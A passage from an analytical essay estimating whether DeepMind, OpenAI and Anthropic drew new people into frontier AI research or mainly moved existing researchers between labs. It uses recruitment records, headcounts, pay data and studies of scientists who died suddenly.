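Google and Facebook were looking for students too. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month. Facebook paid the same and added free housing, while Google's package was worth about $11,000. He thought OpenAI might have lost one candidate over the difference, but believed interns cared mostly about the experience. A student who could get an internship at OpenAI could therefore often get one at a larger company. Many of the larger companies' internships were in ordinary software, so not all of them led to the frontier.

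The seven students might otherwise have each spent two more years at a university before joining a rival. If they had done a fifth as much frontier research there as at a lab, OpenAI would have gained 0.8 researcher-years per student per year by hiring them, or about 11 in all. One software engineer who would otherwise never have entered the field adds almost as much by staying for ten years at the same level of output. If the students would otherwise have waited four years, the gain doubles to about 22.

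The students' extra years still came at a useful time. Prafulla Dhariwal, one of the seven, co-authored the paper on proximal policy optimisation in 2017, the year OpenAI announced that it had hired him full-time. That July, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", and he wanted to grow its staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

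## Were DeepMind's and Anthropic's recruits different?

OpenAI found some of its first staff before rival labs had noticed them. When DeepMind began hiring in 2010, there were hardly any rival labs. Google Brain started in 2011 and FAIR in 2013, so a researcher who turned DeepMind down in its first year would most likely have stayed at a university. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, had already worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. But several of them had first entered AI research through OpenAI, so their earlier careers matter too.

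### DeepMind before Google bought it

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $400 million. Yoshua Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). If he was right, DeepMind employed roughly a quarter of the world's experts on a staff of about 50. Google and Facebook were competing for such experts, but it is less clear that they would have wanted the rest of DeepMind's staff.

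DeepMind's best-known result before the sale was a program that learned to play seven Atari video games using only what appeared on the screen, including the score. It played Breakout, Enduro and Pong better than an expert human. Seven people wrote the paper about it, published in December 2013. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether each of them could have found frontier work at another company by then.

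| Author | Main position before DeepMind | Route through another company |
|---|---|---|
| Volodymyr Mnih | Doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton, Toronto | Likely, at Google |
| Alex Graves | Postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, Toronto | Likely, at Google |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Researcher at NEC's American laboratory, after a doctorate with Yann LeCun | Likely, at Facebook or Google |
| Daan Wierstra | Postdoctoral researcher, Lausanne | Possible |
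| David Silver | Lecturer, University College London | Unlikely |
| Martin Riedmiller | Professor, Freiburg | Unlikely |
| Ioannis Antonoglou | Recent master's graduate, Edinburgh | Unlikely, except in ordinary software |

Six of the seven researchers came from universities, and none came from Google Brain or FAIR. But Mnih, Graves and Kavukcuoglu had good prospects elsewhere. Google already employed Hinton part-time, along with several of his students. LeCun's New York colleague Rob Fergus joined him at Facebook, and LeCun already knew Kavukcuoglu's work.

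Silver, Wierstra and Riedmiller had fewer options because they worked on reinforcement learning. The big companies wanted neural networks mainly to recognise speech, images and text, while MIT Technology Review described reinforcement learning as DeepMind's area of expertise. Silver also had a personal reason to choose DeepMind, since he and Demis Hassabis had worked together at a games company years earlier. So DeepMind probably brought three or four of the seven to the frontier and hired the others at about the time Google or Facebook would have wanted them.

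These seven wrote a famous paper, so they are not a typical sample of the staff, but they fit a wider pattern of hiring from a few academic groups. Graves, Wierstra and Tom Schaul, another early researcher, had all belonged to Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, where DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg earned his doctorate, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014).

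### Did DeepMind take them out of universities?

By 2013 industry labs were hiring the same kind of researcher, so DeepMind may only have taken people out of universities a little early. For example, a postdoctoral researcher who joined DeepMind at the start of 2011 might otherwise have stayed at her university for three years and then joined FAIR. If she would have done a fifth as much frontier research at the university, DeepMind added 2.4 researcher-years. But universities were still close to the frontier then, so she might have done four-fifths as much there, in which case DeepMind added only 0.6. The delay before joining an industry lab would have been even shorter for Mnih, who finished his doctorate in 2013, the year Google bought Hinton's start-up.

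DeepMind's rivals did not create these alternatives in response to it. Google Brain started when few people had heard of DeepMind, and Facebook set up its deep-learning group in September 2013, three months before the Atari paper. Both companies could offer computing power and pay that a university could not. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Microsoft's head of research said that deep-learning experts were earning seven-figure salaries.

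Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind itself, as USI reported. That is good evidence that DeepMind's researchers could have worked elsewhere by early 2014, but weaker evidence about what each of them could have done in 2011, because Facebook was bidding for a team that had already worked together for years and had just produced a striking result.

Bengio refused excellent offers and stayed in Montreal. He said he "just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier", and he valued the freedom to choose long-term problems. He also planned to increase his graduate students from four to 15, partly because companies running out of recruits had begun to give him grants. Universities were therefore training replacements for some of the people they lost, though these students would take years to qualify.

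Other academics joined DeepMind without giving up their university posts. Riedmiller kept his chair in Freiburg until 2015. According to Robohub, Google DeepMind bought two start-ups from the University of Oxford in October 2014 and hired all seven founders, including three professors who kept joint posts at Oxford. A joint post reduces both the loss to the university and the gain to the lab. If a professor would do a fifth as much frontier research at Oxford as at DeepMind, hiring her full-time adds 0.8 of a researcher a year, while hiring her half-time adds 0.4. The three professors had also started companies before DeepMind approached them, so another buyer might have hired them.

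DeepMind did most of its hiring after the sale. Business Insider reported that it grew from 70 employees to more than 350 in the two and a half years to 2016, and that it hired researchers from Facebook, Oxford and Cambridge. It is hard to credit DeepMind with most of those jobs, because Google was paying for them and could have created many of them at Google Brain instead. The strongest case that DeepMind brought new people to the frontier therefore rests on a few dozen recruits from 2010 to 2012.

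### Where Anthropic's founders came from

Anthropic's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists seven co-founders. Some sources add an eighth, Benjamin Mann, who left OpenAI around the same time. All seven in the prospectus had worked with OpenAI, but only two had gone there from a leading industry lab.

| Co-founder | Position before OpenAI | Work at OpenAI | Likely alternative to joining OpenAI |
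|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Vice-president of research | Google Brain |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Led research into how neural networks work inside | Google Brain |
| Tom Brown | Grouper | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Software, perhaps AI later |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor, Johns Hopkins | Consultant on scaling laws | Physics |
| Sam McCandlish | Postdoctoral physicist, Boston University | Research on scaling laws | Physics, finance or data science |
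| Jack Clark | Journalist, Bloomberg | Policy director | Journalism |
| Daniela Amodei | Stripe | Vice-president of safety and policy | Management at another company |

Clark and Daniela Amodei were not researchers, so OpenAI did not directly add to frontier research by hiring them. Of the other five, OpenAI hired two from Google and probably brought three into frontier research.

In January 2020 the physicists Kaplan and McCandlish, with colleagues, published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors decline as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. They found that each relationship followed a simple curve called a power law, so a lab could test small models and predict how well a much larger one would do before paying to train it. Both men also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which followed in May. Neither man's background in machine learning would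 have put him on a list of the field's top 50 researchers in 2015.

Both might have reached AI by another route. Dario Amodei had trained as a physicist too, and he entered the field through Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he was a lead author on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. So at least one large company was willing to hire physicists before OpenAI existed. Kaplan was also a friend of Amodei's. Without OpenAI, Amodei would probably have stayed at Google Brain and could have invited Kaplan to join him. But Kaplan had a secure professorship and no need to change fields, so without an invitation he would most likely have remained a physicist.

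Brown's career shows how quickly a newcomer's options can improve. In 2015, he was a self-taught engineer from Grouper and an unlikely recruit for Google Brain. His first period at OpenAI gave him experience and a publication record that made other labs willing to hire him, and he worked at Google Brain before returning to OpenAI to build GPT-3. His later moves between labs added little to the total number of frontier researchers.

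### The move from OpenAI to Anthropic

In December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving to start a new project, which became Anthropic. AI Business reported that by June 2021, the only publicly listed Anthropic employee who had not worked at OpenAI was Andrew Jones, the founder of Cartograph.ai. When Anthropic announced its first funding, it listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier research. The team had helped build the most capable language model of 2020, so they were already at the frontier before they joined Anthropic.

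The move from OpenAI to Anthropic was mere reshuffling only if the people who moved would otherwise have stayed in frontier research, and some might not have. They left because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, and others who left around then did not go to a rival lab. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team, founded a small non-profit. Jacob Jackson left for a project of his own, according to the online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Kaplan could have gone back to physics full-time. If even three of Anthropic's first dozen staff would otherwise have left frontier research, the direct gain was three researchers, although their employment records would show only a change of employer.

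Most of the group probably would have continued doing frontier research. DeepMind and Google Brain were both working on large language models by then and had good reason to hire the people who had built GPT-3. The group could also have stayed at OpenAI, as several researchers who cared about safety did.

### How one team becomes two

A split can enlarge the workforce even if every founder would have done the same work anyway. Suppose ten people leave a lab of 100 to start a new one. The old lab replaces six of them, and the new lab hires 20 people to work with its founders. The two labs now employ 126 people instead of 100. The split caused this increase only if the old lab would not have hired as many people by itself. The 26 hires are new to the frontier only if they did not come from a third lab.

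OpenAI was going to grow anyway. Ilya Sutskever had wanted 200 staff by January 2020, a year before the split. Some of the extra work in two labs is also duplication, because each must build its own systems for training models. Therefore, 26 more people do not necessarily produce 26 per cent more research.

Anthropic had about a dozen publicly known staff in June 2021 and around 40 people at its second funding round in 2022, according to Anthropic. Both labs grew very fast in 2023, as did two companies unconnected to the split, the language model developer Cohere and the video software maker Synthesia. The headcounts are from The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

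| Company | Staff in early 2023 | Staff in late 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 253% |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 105% |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | 83% |
| Synthesia | 139 | 300 | 116% |

Cohere and Synthesia together grew by 99 per cent in 2023, which is a rough guide to how much a company that had never split would have grown in the boom after ChatGPT. At that rate, a single company with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined staff of 460 would have ended the year with about 915 people. The two actually had 1,070. On this estimate, the split accounts for 155 of the 610 people they added, and **about 75 per cent of their growth in 2023 was not due to it**.

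That calculation assumes OpenAI would have created the jobs that Anthropic added before 2023. If OpenAI had created none of them, a single company would have started 2023 with about 387 people, including Anthropic's first dozen, and added about 383 during the year. The share of the two labs' growth that cannot be credited to the split would then fall to about 63 per cent. The estimate may also be wrong in the other direction, because a company of 85 can triple its staff much more easily than one of 375, whatever its history. Two comparison companies are too few to settle the matter, and Epoch AI warns that staff counts are not consistent between companies.

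Most of the additional people may already have been working at the frontier. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year by focusing on senior staff from leading companies and theoretical physicists who learned quickly. If the senior staff came from other AI labs, hiring them mostly moved researchers between employers. The physicists are more likely to have been drawn into the field, as Kaplan and McCandlish were, though by 2024 many more companies would have considered hiring them. Fortune (2025) reported a venture capital firm's analysis which found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, but this ratio does not show how many people moved.

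Anthropic's largest growth came later, from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Most of the new staff were probably not researchers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up only 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI.

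If Anthropic had hired researchers in the same proportion as it advertised for them, about 520 of the 4,360 people it added would have been researchers. This figure is very rough, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and many engineers outside the research category help train frontier models. It also doesn't account for what those people would have done otherwise. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and if its customers had bought from OpenAI or Google instead, those companies would have needed more staff to serve them.

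### The three labs compared

The labs most likely to bring new people to the frontier did not necessarily add the most by hiring them. DeepMind's first recruits had few other industry jobs open to them, but they could have done good frontier research at a university. By 2021 university researchers were much further behind, so Anthropic added more with each new person it brought to the frontier. Its first staff, however, were already working there, at OpenAI. OpenAI did its own early hiring between these two periods, when the big labs were already competing for well-known researchers but had shown less interest in engineers from other fields.

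| | DeepMind, 2010–2014 | OpenAI, 2015–2017 | Anthropic, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives for recruits | Few in industry at first, then Google and Facebook by 2013 | Several leading labs for known researchers, far fewer for outside engineers | OpenAI, Google and DeepMind for the founders; many companies for later recruits |
| Main source of recruits | Universities | Universities and software, finance or other work, in equal numbers | OpenAI for the first staff; other companies and physics among later sources |
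| Most likely direct effect | Drew some people in, often only a few years early | Drew in many engineers and moved the best-known researchers | Moved nearly all the first staff; drew in an unknown share of later recruits |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: seven authors and estimates of total staff | Moderate: 45 named recruits, but few recorded outside offers | Strong for the first dozen, weak for the thousands hired later |

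## Did a safety mission or higher pay enlarge the pool of researchers?

Staff lists and job offers show where a lab's recruits came from and where else they could have worked, but they provide little evidence of two other ways a lab can add to frontier research. Its mission may attract people who wouldn't have joined a company lab at any salary. A new lab's competition for staff also raises pay, which may draw people into the field who then work for other employers. A lab could add researchers in either way even if it hired all its famous scientists from Google.

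### How OpenAI used its mission to recruit

OpenAI's founders wrote their launch announcement mainly for the people they hoped to hire. Nearly three weeks before the launch, Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk an early draft and said the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk wanted a version for the general public that ended with a link to a longer, more technical one for recruits. Three days before the launch, he sent Sam Altman a new opening and told him that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

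In his draft, Musk described a company with no obligation to make money that would spread AI widely to keep its power from being "overly concentrated". He acknowledged that the pay was "low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the best people in the field would care more about the goal. Altman rewrote the middle but kept the sentence about pay. In the version OpenAI published, the founders warned that the work was difficult but didn't mention pay. Neither draft mentioned any danger except the concentration of power, so the mission recruits read about was mostly independence and public benefit.

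Altman thought the pitch was working. On launch day, an hour after hearing that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, he told Musk that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He had already asked to raise everyone's pay, though, to show that OpenAI would look after them.

Even with the mission, recruits still cared about money. Ian Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the San Francisco Bay Area, and OpenAI ended up roughly matching his pay at Google. When Andrew Tulloch hesitated over leaving Facebook, Brockman wondered whether to tell him to come only if he was excited enough to take the pay cut. Both men already worked for companies with leading AI labs, so in their cases OpenAI was competing for people already in the field.

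Openness was also part of the appeal. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name the published emails omit warned Musk that giving AI technology away might make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and could then stop sharing its science. He added that sharing everything was, for the time being, "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment, and Musk agreed.

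Sutskever had good reason to think so, because academics build their careers on publishing. But Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR let their researchers publish too, so a scientist who wanted to share her work did not need to join OpenAI. Openness probably mattered most to people who also distrusted large companies for other reasons.

### Whom could a mission add?

A survey of why researchers joined a lab would not show how much its mission enlarged the pool unless it also covered what they would have done otherwise. Suppose that 30 recruits all say they joined because of the mission. Without it, 20 would have joined rival labs, six would have stayed at universities, and four would have kept jobs outside AI. If a university researcher does a fifth as much frontier research as someone at a lab, the direct gain is 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 1, or the equivalent of 8.8 lab researchers, less than a third of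 the 30 recruited.

A mission could attract some academics, such as Yoshua Bengio, more easily than a salary could. He had refused company offers that would have multiplied his pay, but he agreed to advise OpenAI. He kept his professorship in Montreal, though, so OpenAI gained an adviser rather than a full-time researcher.

A safety mission could also attract people who were worried about AI and had no particular wish to build it. Paul Christiano, one of the seven interns who had taken full-time jobs at OpenAI by January 2017, was probably one of them. When he left, he started a small non-profit instead of joining a rival lab, which suggests the size of a lab's models was not his main concern. Without OpenAI, he might well have worked on safety at a university or a charity.

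Whether hiring Christiano added to frontier research depends on whether safety research counts. He was first author of the 2017 paper on using people's judgments to train AI systems, which he wrote as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to turn its language models into ChatGPT. Work meant to make AI safer can therefore also make a lab's best systems more useful. Other safety research, such as writing tests for dangerous behaviour, may do much less to advance the systems. Counting every safety researcher as a frontier researcher would therefore overstate what a mission adds, though some, like Christiano, belong in the count.

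A mission can also reduce the number of people drawn into the field by pay. If people accept less money to work for a cause, the lab can hire them without raising pay much at other companies. OpenAI planned in 2015 to rely on its mission, but by February 2016 Musk was telling Brockman "Let's go higher" on pay, which made OpenAI more like any other company bidding for researchers.

### Advice to work at the labs

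People who worried about AI had sources of advice besides the labs' own announcements. In 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at leading AI labs, with the verdict "it's complicated". The organization thought that some of these jobs could do a great deal to reduce the risk of a catastrophe and that others could be very harmful. Its best guess was that work that broadly made AI more capable was probably harmful, because it left less time to prepare. For example, it advised readers not to work on making the training of very large models more efficient unless they were confident that the lab was a force for good.

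Yet 80,000 Hours also called the labs an excellent place to start a career. It argued that a junior employee would have little effect on the world at first, good or bad, but would gain skills, contacts and a reputation. This is an argument for joining the frontier workforce even in a job that does little for safety. 80,000 Hours asked 22 informed people whether someone who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advanced AI's capabilities, and the 11 who answered gave a range of views.

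80,000 Hours favoured the three safety-motivated labs, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which it judged were taking existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) more seriously than other labs. It guessed that Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were worse choices for most of its readers because they had no teams working on that risk. A reader who agreed would have been unlikely to go to Meta if the three labs had not existed. Her realistic alternatives were a doctorate, a government job or safety research elsewhere, so a lab that hired her for frontier work would have added a new researcher to the frontier.

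But the same review warned that these jobs were "extremely competitive to enter". If a lab had ten good applicants for every post, a reader who was hired mostly changed who did the work. The frontier still gained a person if the applicant she beat went to another frontier lab that was short of staff, but not if he went back to ordinary software work. The review also appeared too late to explain the first hires at any of the three labs, so it can help explain only their later growth.

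80,000 Hours revised its advice in 2024, after events had made it more worried about frontier AI companies. It still recommends working at them in several of its career reviews. The current version of the advice, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, says that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. By summer 2024, 80,000 Hours counted Meta among the leading companies and Mistral and xAI as contenders. Since 2015, researchers who simply wanted to build powerful AI had therefore gained more potential employers than those who wanted a safety job at a frontier company.

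Most people who train for safety research do not go straight into making AI more capable. MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety, found that 78 per cent of the alumni it analysed were working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and 1.4 per cent on capabilities. In later career data, safety jobs outnumbered capabilities jobs by about eight to one. These are the programme's own figures, and they do not show how many of the safety jobs also improve a company's products.

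Defenders of such programmes often argue from the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. If 10,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that sent 500 people into each would lower the ratio from ten to one to seven to one. That might benefit safety overall, but it would also enlarge the capabilities workforce by 5 per cent, and that increase is the relevant measure of whether the movement added frontier researchers.

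### Did people worried about AI build the frontier?

Some people in the safety movement fear that it helped create the leading AI labs, as well as supplying them with recruits. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) explains the closure of a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. In it, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation ran the office, wrote that ideas from AI alignment, the rationality community and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought this had probably brought advanced AI a good deal closer. He would have felt better about a world without the three labs, though he said he was quite uncertain.

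If Habryka is right about the founding of the labs, the movement shares responsibility for everyone the labs drew in, including recruits who had never thought about the dangers of AI. It would share responsibility for the hiring of Alex Ray from Planet Labs, for example, even if he came only for an interesting job. For OpenAI, the emails support the part of this claim that says fears about AI motivated the founders. In June 2015 Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in 2016 Musk wrote to a journalist that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI to keep AI out of the control of any one company or person. The emails are weaker evidence that the movement gave the founders these fears, since Musk also had a personal rivalry with Google.

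Habryka also believed that people worried about advanced AI had been responsible for "a very substantial fraction" of progress towards it, and that people who think about it all day are much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher. He admitted that the movement might simply attract people who are clever or open to strange ideas, but he found this explanation somewhat less likely.

If the movement merely attracted talented people, many of them would have been productive at Google or in another field anyway, and the frontier gained only those who came from other fields. If thinking about advanced AI made people better at building it, the movement also made researchers already at the frontier more productive. Dario Amodei fits either explanation. He was already a capable researcher at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI, but he might not have led anything like GPT-3 if he had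 stayed at Google.

Many of the field's leading scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Alex Graves and Ilya Sutskever, would have worked on neural networks without encouragement from the safety movement. This is good evidence that people worried about AI did not build the frontier by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about engineers such as Tom Brown, who had no research record. The surviving evidence on job offers has the same limitation, because it also comes from people who were already famous.

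Pace complained that many newcomers to effective altruism were looking for "an interesting, well-paying job" among pleasant people and had no deep wish to do good. He was describing the movement in general, not the labs' staff. If some of the labs' applicants were like this, their stated belief in the mission is poor evidence that pay would not have brought them to another company.

The economist Tyler Cowen read the same messages and drew a more cheerful conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he called the movement's influence "truly remarkable" and congratulated it. He also argued that interest in AI safety cannot be separated from AI progress, because nobody would care much about safety without it. For recruits, this would mean that impressive AI systems made people worry, and that the worry led some of them to the labs. That is plausible for people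 who joined Anthropic after ChatGPT appeared. It doesn't fit Shane Legg, who was already worried about AI around the time he helped found DeepMind, before the breakthrough in image recognition.

Cowen also called people who warn of doom "the greatest accelerationists" because, he argued, their warnings give national security officials influence over AI. The remark is therefore not evidence about whether the movement supplied researchers.

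Anthropic's harshest critics argue that its founders sped up AI twice, first by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. They also say that respected figures in the safety movement encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic. That encouragement cannot explain the company's first dozen staff, nearly all of whom came from OpenAI. It may have led some of the next few hundred to join, but the critics have not shown how many, or what those engineers would have done instead.

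The critics' case is stronger on what the founders did than on how many people they brought in. They argue that Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with ten thousand chips when many of his colleagues were sceptical, and that Google's leaders refused to make a comparable effort until ChatGPT alarmed them. If so, Amodei's move from Google to OpenAI greatly increased his output at the frontier without changing the number of frontier researchers. The usual assumption that a move between labs adds nothing directly would then be badly wrong in his case.

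A rival argument rests on an imagined history in which nobody worried about AI and none of the three labs existed. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models as dull office software, and engineers use reinforcement learning to route traffic and sell advertisements. Companies later discover that larger models are much more capable, and progress is then faster and less careful than it has been in reality. According to this argument, AI development without the safety movement might have been delayed only slightly and been much less cautious.

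The story is fiction, but it complicates the claim that the labs only moved people around. Many of its researchers work on ordinary products at the same large companies. A lab that hired one of them from an advertising project to work on general AI would have drawn her into frontier research, even though her employment record would show a move between AI employers. The story probably exaggerates, because Google Brain was already training large language models by early 2016. Rafał Józefowicz worked on them there, so he did not need OpenAI to bring him to the frontier.

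More recently, people in the movement have argued about how much of the work on AI capabilities they are responsible for. Some say that safety researchers were always a small share of the people working on capabilities but a large share of the few who took human-level AI seriously, and so ended up helping to create the labs. They argue that one more worried recruit makes little difference now that most leading labs take the idea seriously. Others reply that creating a lab should count as work on capabilities, which would make the movement responsible for a very large share of the past decade's progress.

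That reply is fair about the labs' founding, but it doesn't justify crediting the movement with everything the labs produced. Many of the labs' recruits would have done a good deal of frontier research elsewhere, so even if the movement is responsible for the labs, an estimate of its effect has to subtract that research.

### Does higher pay bring in more researchers?

A lab without a safety mission could enlarge the field by offering higher pay. How much the field would grow depends on how quickly new people can learn to do the job.

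*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), by the economist Austan Goolsbee, found that when the American government spent more on research, much of the money went to higher pay for existing scientists. Most research spending goes on researchers' pay, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. In national survey data on wages, the effect was particularly strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Goolsbee concluded that estimates that ignored this effect could overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Higher pay also raised costs for companies that received no government money, which could lead them to do less research.

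OpenAI gave its founding team raises the day after its launch. The team had already agreed to join, so the raises added no researchers to the pool. At best, they stopped some of the team from going to DeepMind, where they would have done frontier research anyway.

Goolsbee's result probably applies less well to the engineers OpenAI hired. A physicist needs many years of training, but Brown prepared for AI research with six months of full-time study, and Yura Burda had been in machine learning for only 18 months when OpenAI announced his hiring. A lab willing to hire people with so little experience in the field could choose from a far larger group than the existing AI researchers. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish came from physics, one of the fields in which Goolsbee found that extra money mainly raised pay. Their moves took two researchers away from physics, but that does not reduce the gain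 to frontier AI research.

It is less clear that pay attracted them. OpenAI's standard offer in early 2016 was several times what a postdoctoral physicist earned. But physicists who wanted to be rich could already work in finance, and good programmers could earn high salaries at Google or Facebook. The new opportunity for these people was to be hired to do AI research without a doctorate in it.

Higher pay takes much longer to increase the number of new AI doctorates. A student who started one because of the salaries of 2016 would typically have finished in 2021 or later. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2023 that AI's share of new American computer science doctorates rose from 10.2 per cent in 2010 to 14.9 per cent in 2020, and then to 19.1 per cent in 2021. Most of those who graduated by 2020 had begun their studies before OpenAI opened. The jump in 2021 came at about the right time to be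 a response to 2016 salaries, but students were also reacting to the success of deep learning and to AlphaGo's victory over one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. These probably influenced them at least as much as OpenAI did, since it was then a small non-profit.

The number of university places also limits the response. Bengio, for example, could plan to take on more graduate students partly because companies had begun to give him grants. Money spent on training increased the number of researchers more directly than money spent outbidding Google for someone already trained.

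An invented example shows how much the delay matters. As before, each new job adds *s* / (*s* + *d*) workers, where *s* is the number of people a small pay rise attracts and *d* is the number of jobs it leads employers to cut.

| Time since the new lab opened | *s* | *d* | Workers added by 100 new posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, when few outsiders are ready | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Third year, after engineers have retrained | 4 | 4 | 50 |
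| Sixth year, after more students have finished doctorates | 6 | 4 | 60 |

A new lab cannot add more workers to the field than the posts it creates, however fast people respond, unless it also leads its rivals to expand. Some of these added workers are also already counted in the backfill gain. If OpenAI takes a researcher from Google and Google raises its pay to attract a replacement from outside the field, the formula for net effect already includes that replacement, so adding a separate gain for higher pay would count the same person twice.

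### Was pay rising before OpenAI?

Companies were paying leading AI researchers very large sums before OpenAI existed. In January 2014, almost two years before OpenAI's launch, Bloomberg Businessweek quoted Peter Lee of Microsoft Research as saying that a top deep-learning expert cost about as much as a top NFL quarterback prospect. The American job records also show a steep rise in top pay between 2001 and 2021, but that period is too long to date the rise precisely.

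Brockman's list of rival salaries supports the same conclusion, even though he wrote it ten weeks after the launch. He noted that much of Tulloch's $800,000 a year from Facebook was stock that was still vesting, or being handed over in stages. Facebook had probably promised most of that stock before OpenAI began recruiting. Musk also knew how much the big companies were spending. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce far more than $100 million in funding, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and proposed $1 billion.

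DeepMind had been hiring since 2010, so its effect on the field should not be dated from OpenAI's launch. Google paid more than $400 million for the company when it had about 50 people, or roughly $8 million per employee. Other researchers, and the companies that wanted them, could see what a good team might be worth, so DeepMind may have helped to raise pay before OpenAI existed. It was not the only cause, because Google had already bought Hinton's start-up and Facebook had hired LeCun, and both companies wanted neural networks for their own products.

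OpenAI was too small to change pay across the whole field. Its 45 early technical recruits were about 0.15 per cent of the roughly 30,000 AI researchers in the American job records for the late 2010s. It was large enough to affect pay among the few dozen best-known researchers, where Altman hoped to find his first staff. But a researcher like Sutskever takes more than a year to train, so higher pay at that level mostly went to the same people. Hiring programmers from Dropbox or Palantir had almost no effect on programmers' pay, but those hires were the most likely to bring someone new to the frontier.

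By the mid-2020s the labs were hiring and paying on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic together employed more than 1,000 people at the end of 2023 and several times as many by 2026, and the best-paid researchers at frontier labs were earning over $30 million a year. Pay was already rising before 2015, but that does not show it would have reached this level without the safety-motivated labs. Some software engineers could respond to higher pay by retraining within a year or two, but a student who began a doctorate because of 2023 salaries is unlikely to finish before 2028.

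## What happens to research when leading scientists leave?

When a new lab hires a scientist from Google, the gain to the field depends partly on how much research Google loses, which the backfill term of the net-effect formula is meant to capture. Google's results after the departure are a poor measure of that loss, because people choose when to leave. A scientist may resign because his project is going badly, in which case the team's results would have got worse even if he had stayed.

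Economists have therefore studied scientists who left for reasons unrelated to their careers, because they died suddenly or because a government expelled them for their ancestry. They usually compare people who lost a colleague with similar people who did not. If a dead scientist's co-authors each go from ten papers a year to eight, while similar scientists go from ten to nine, the death accounts for one of the two lost papers, because the co-authors would have written one fewer anyway. This works only if the two groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way, so economists check that it did so before the loss.

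### What collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction*, by the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), covers 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. These scientists had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists matched 96 per cent of the co-authors with researchers who had similar publication records, had been in research for about as long, and had worked with a leading scientist who did not die.

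After the death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other scientists cite its journal. Excluding papers written with the dead scientist, it fell by about 5 per cent, so the loss went beyond their joint projects. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues gave the comparison group's collaborators invented dates of death and found no effect.

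The average star had 47 of these co-authors, so a 5 per cent loss for each added up to the whole output of about two and a half of them. Since the stars had published only about 1.6 times as many papers as the typical co-author, their influence on other people may have mattered more than their own work. This is a rough comparison, partly because it counts a lost paper twice if two co-authors would have written it together.

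The co-authors seem to have suffered more from losing the star's ideas than from losing the star's favours. Those whose star had sat on a government grant panel did no worse than the rest, nor did those who had worked at the star's institution. The decline was much steeper among co-authors who studied the same topics as the star. Co-authors of the most cited quarter of stars had a decline of about 11 per cent, against about 3 per cent for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

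Engineers at an AI company may have more in common with inventors than with medical professors. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It matched each one to a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. It then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of their living counterparts.

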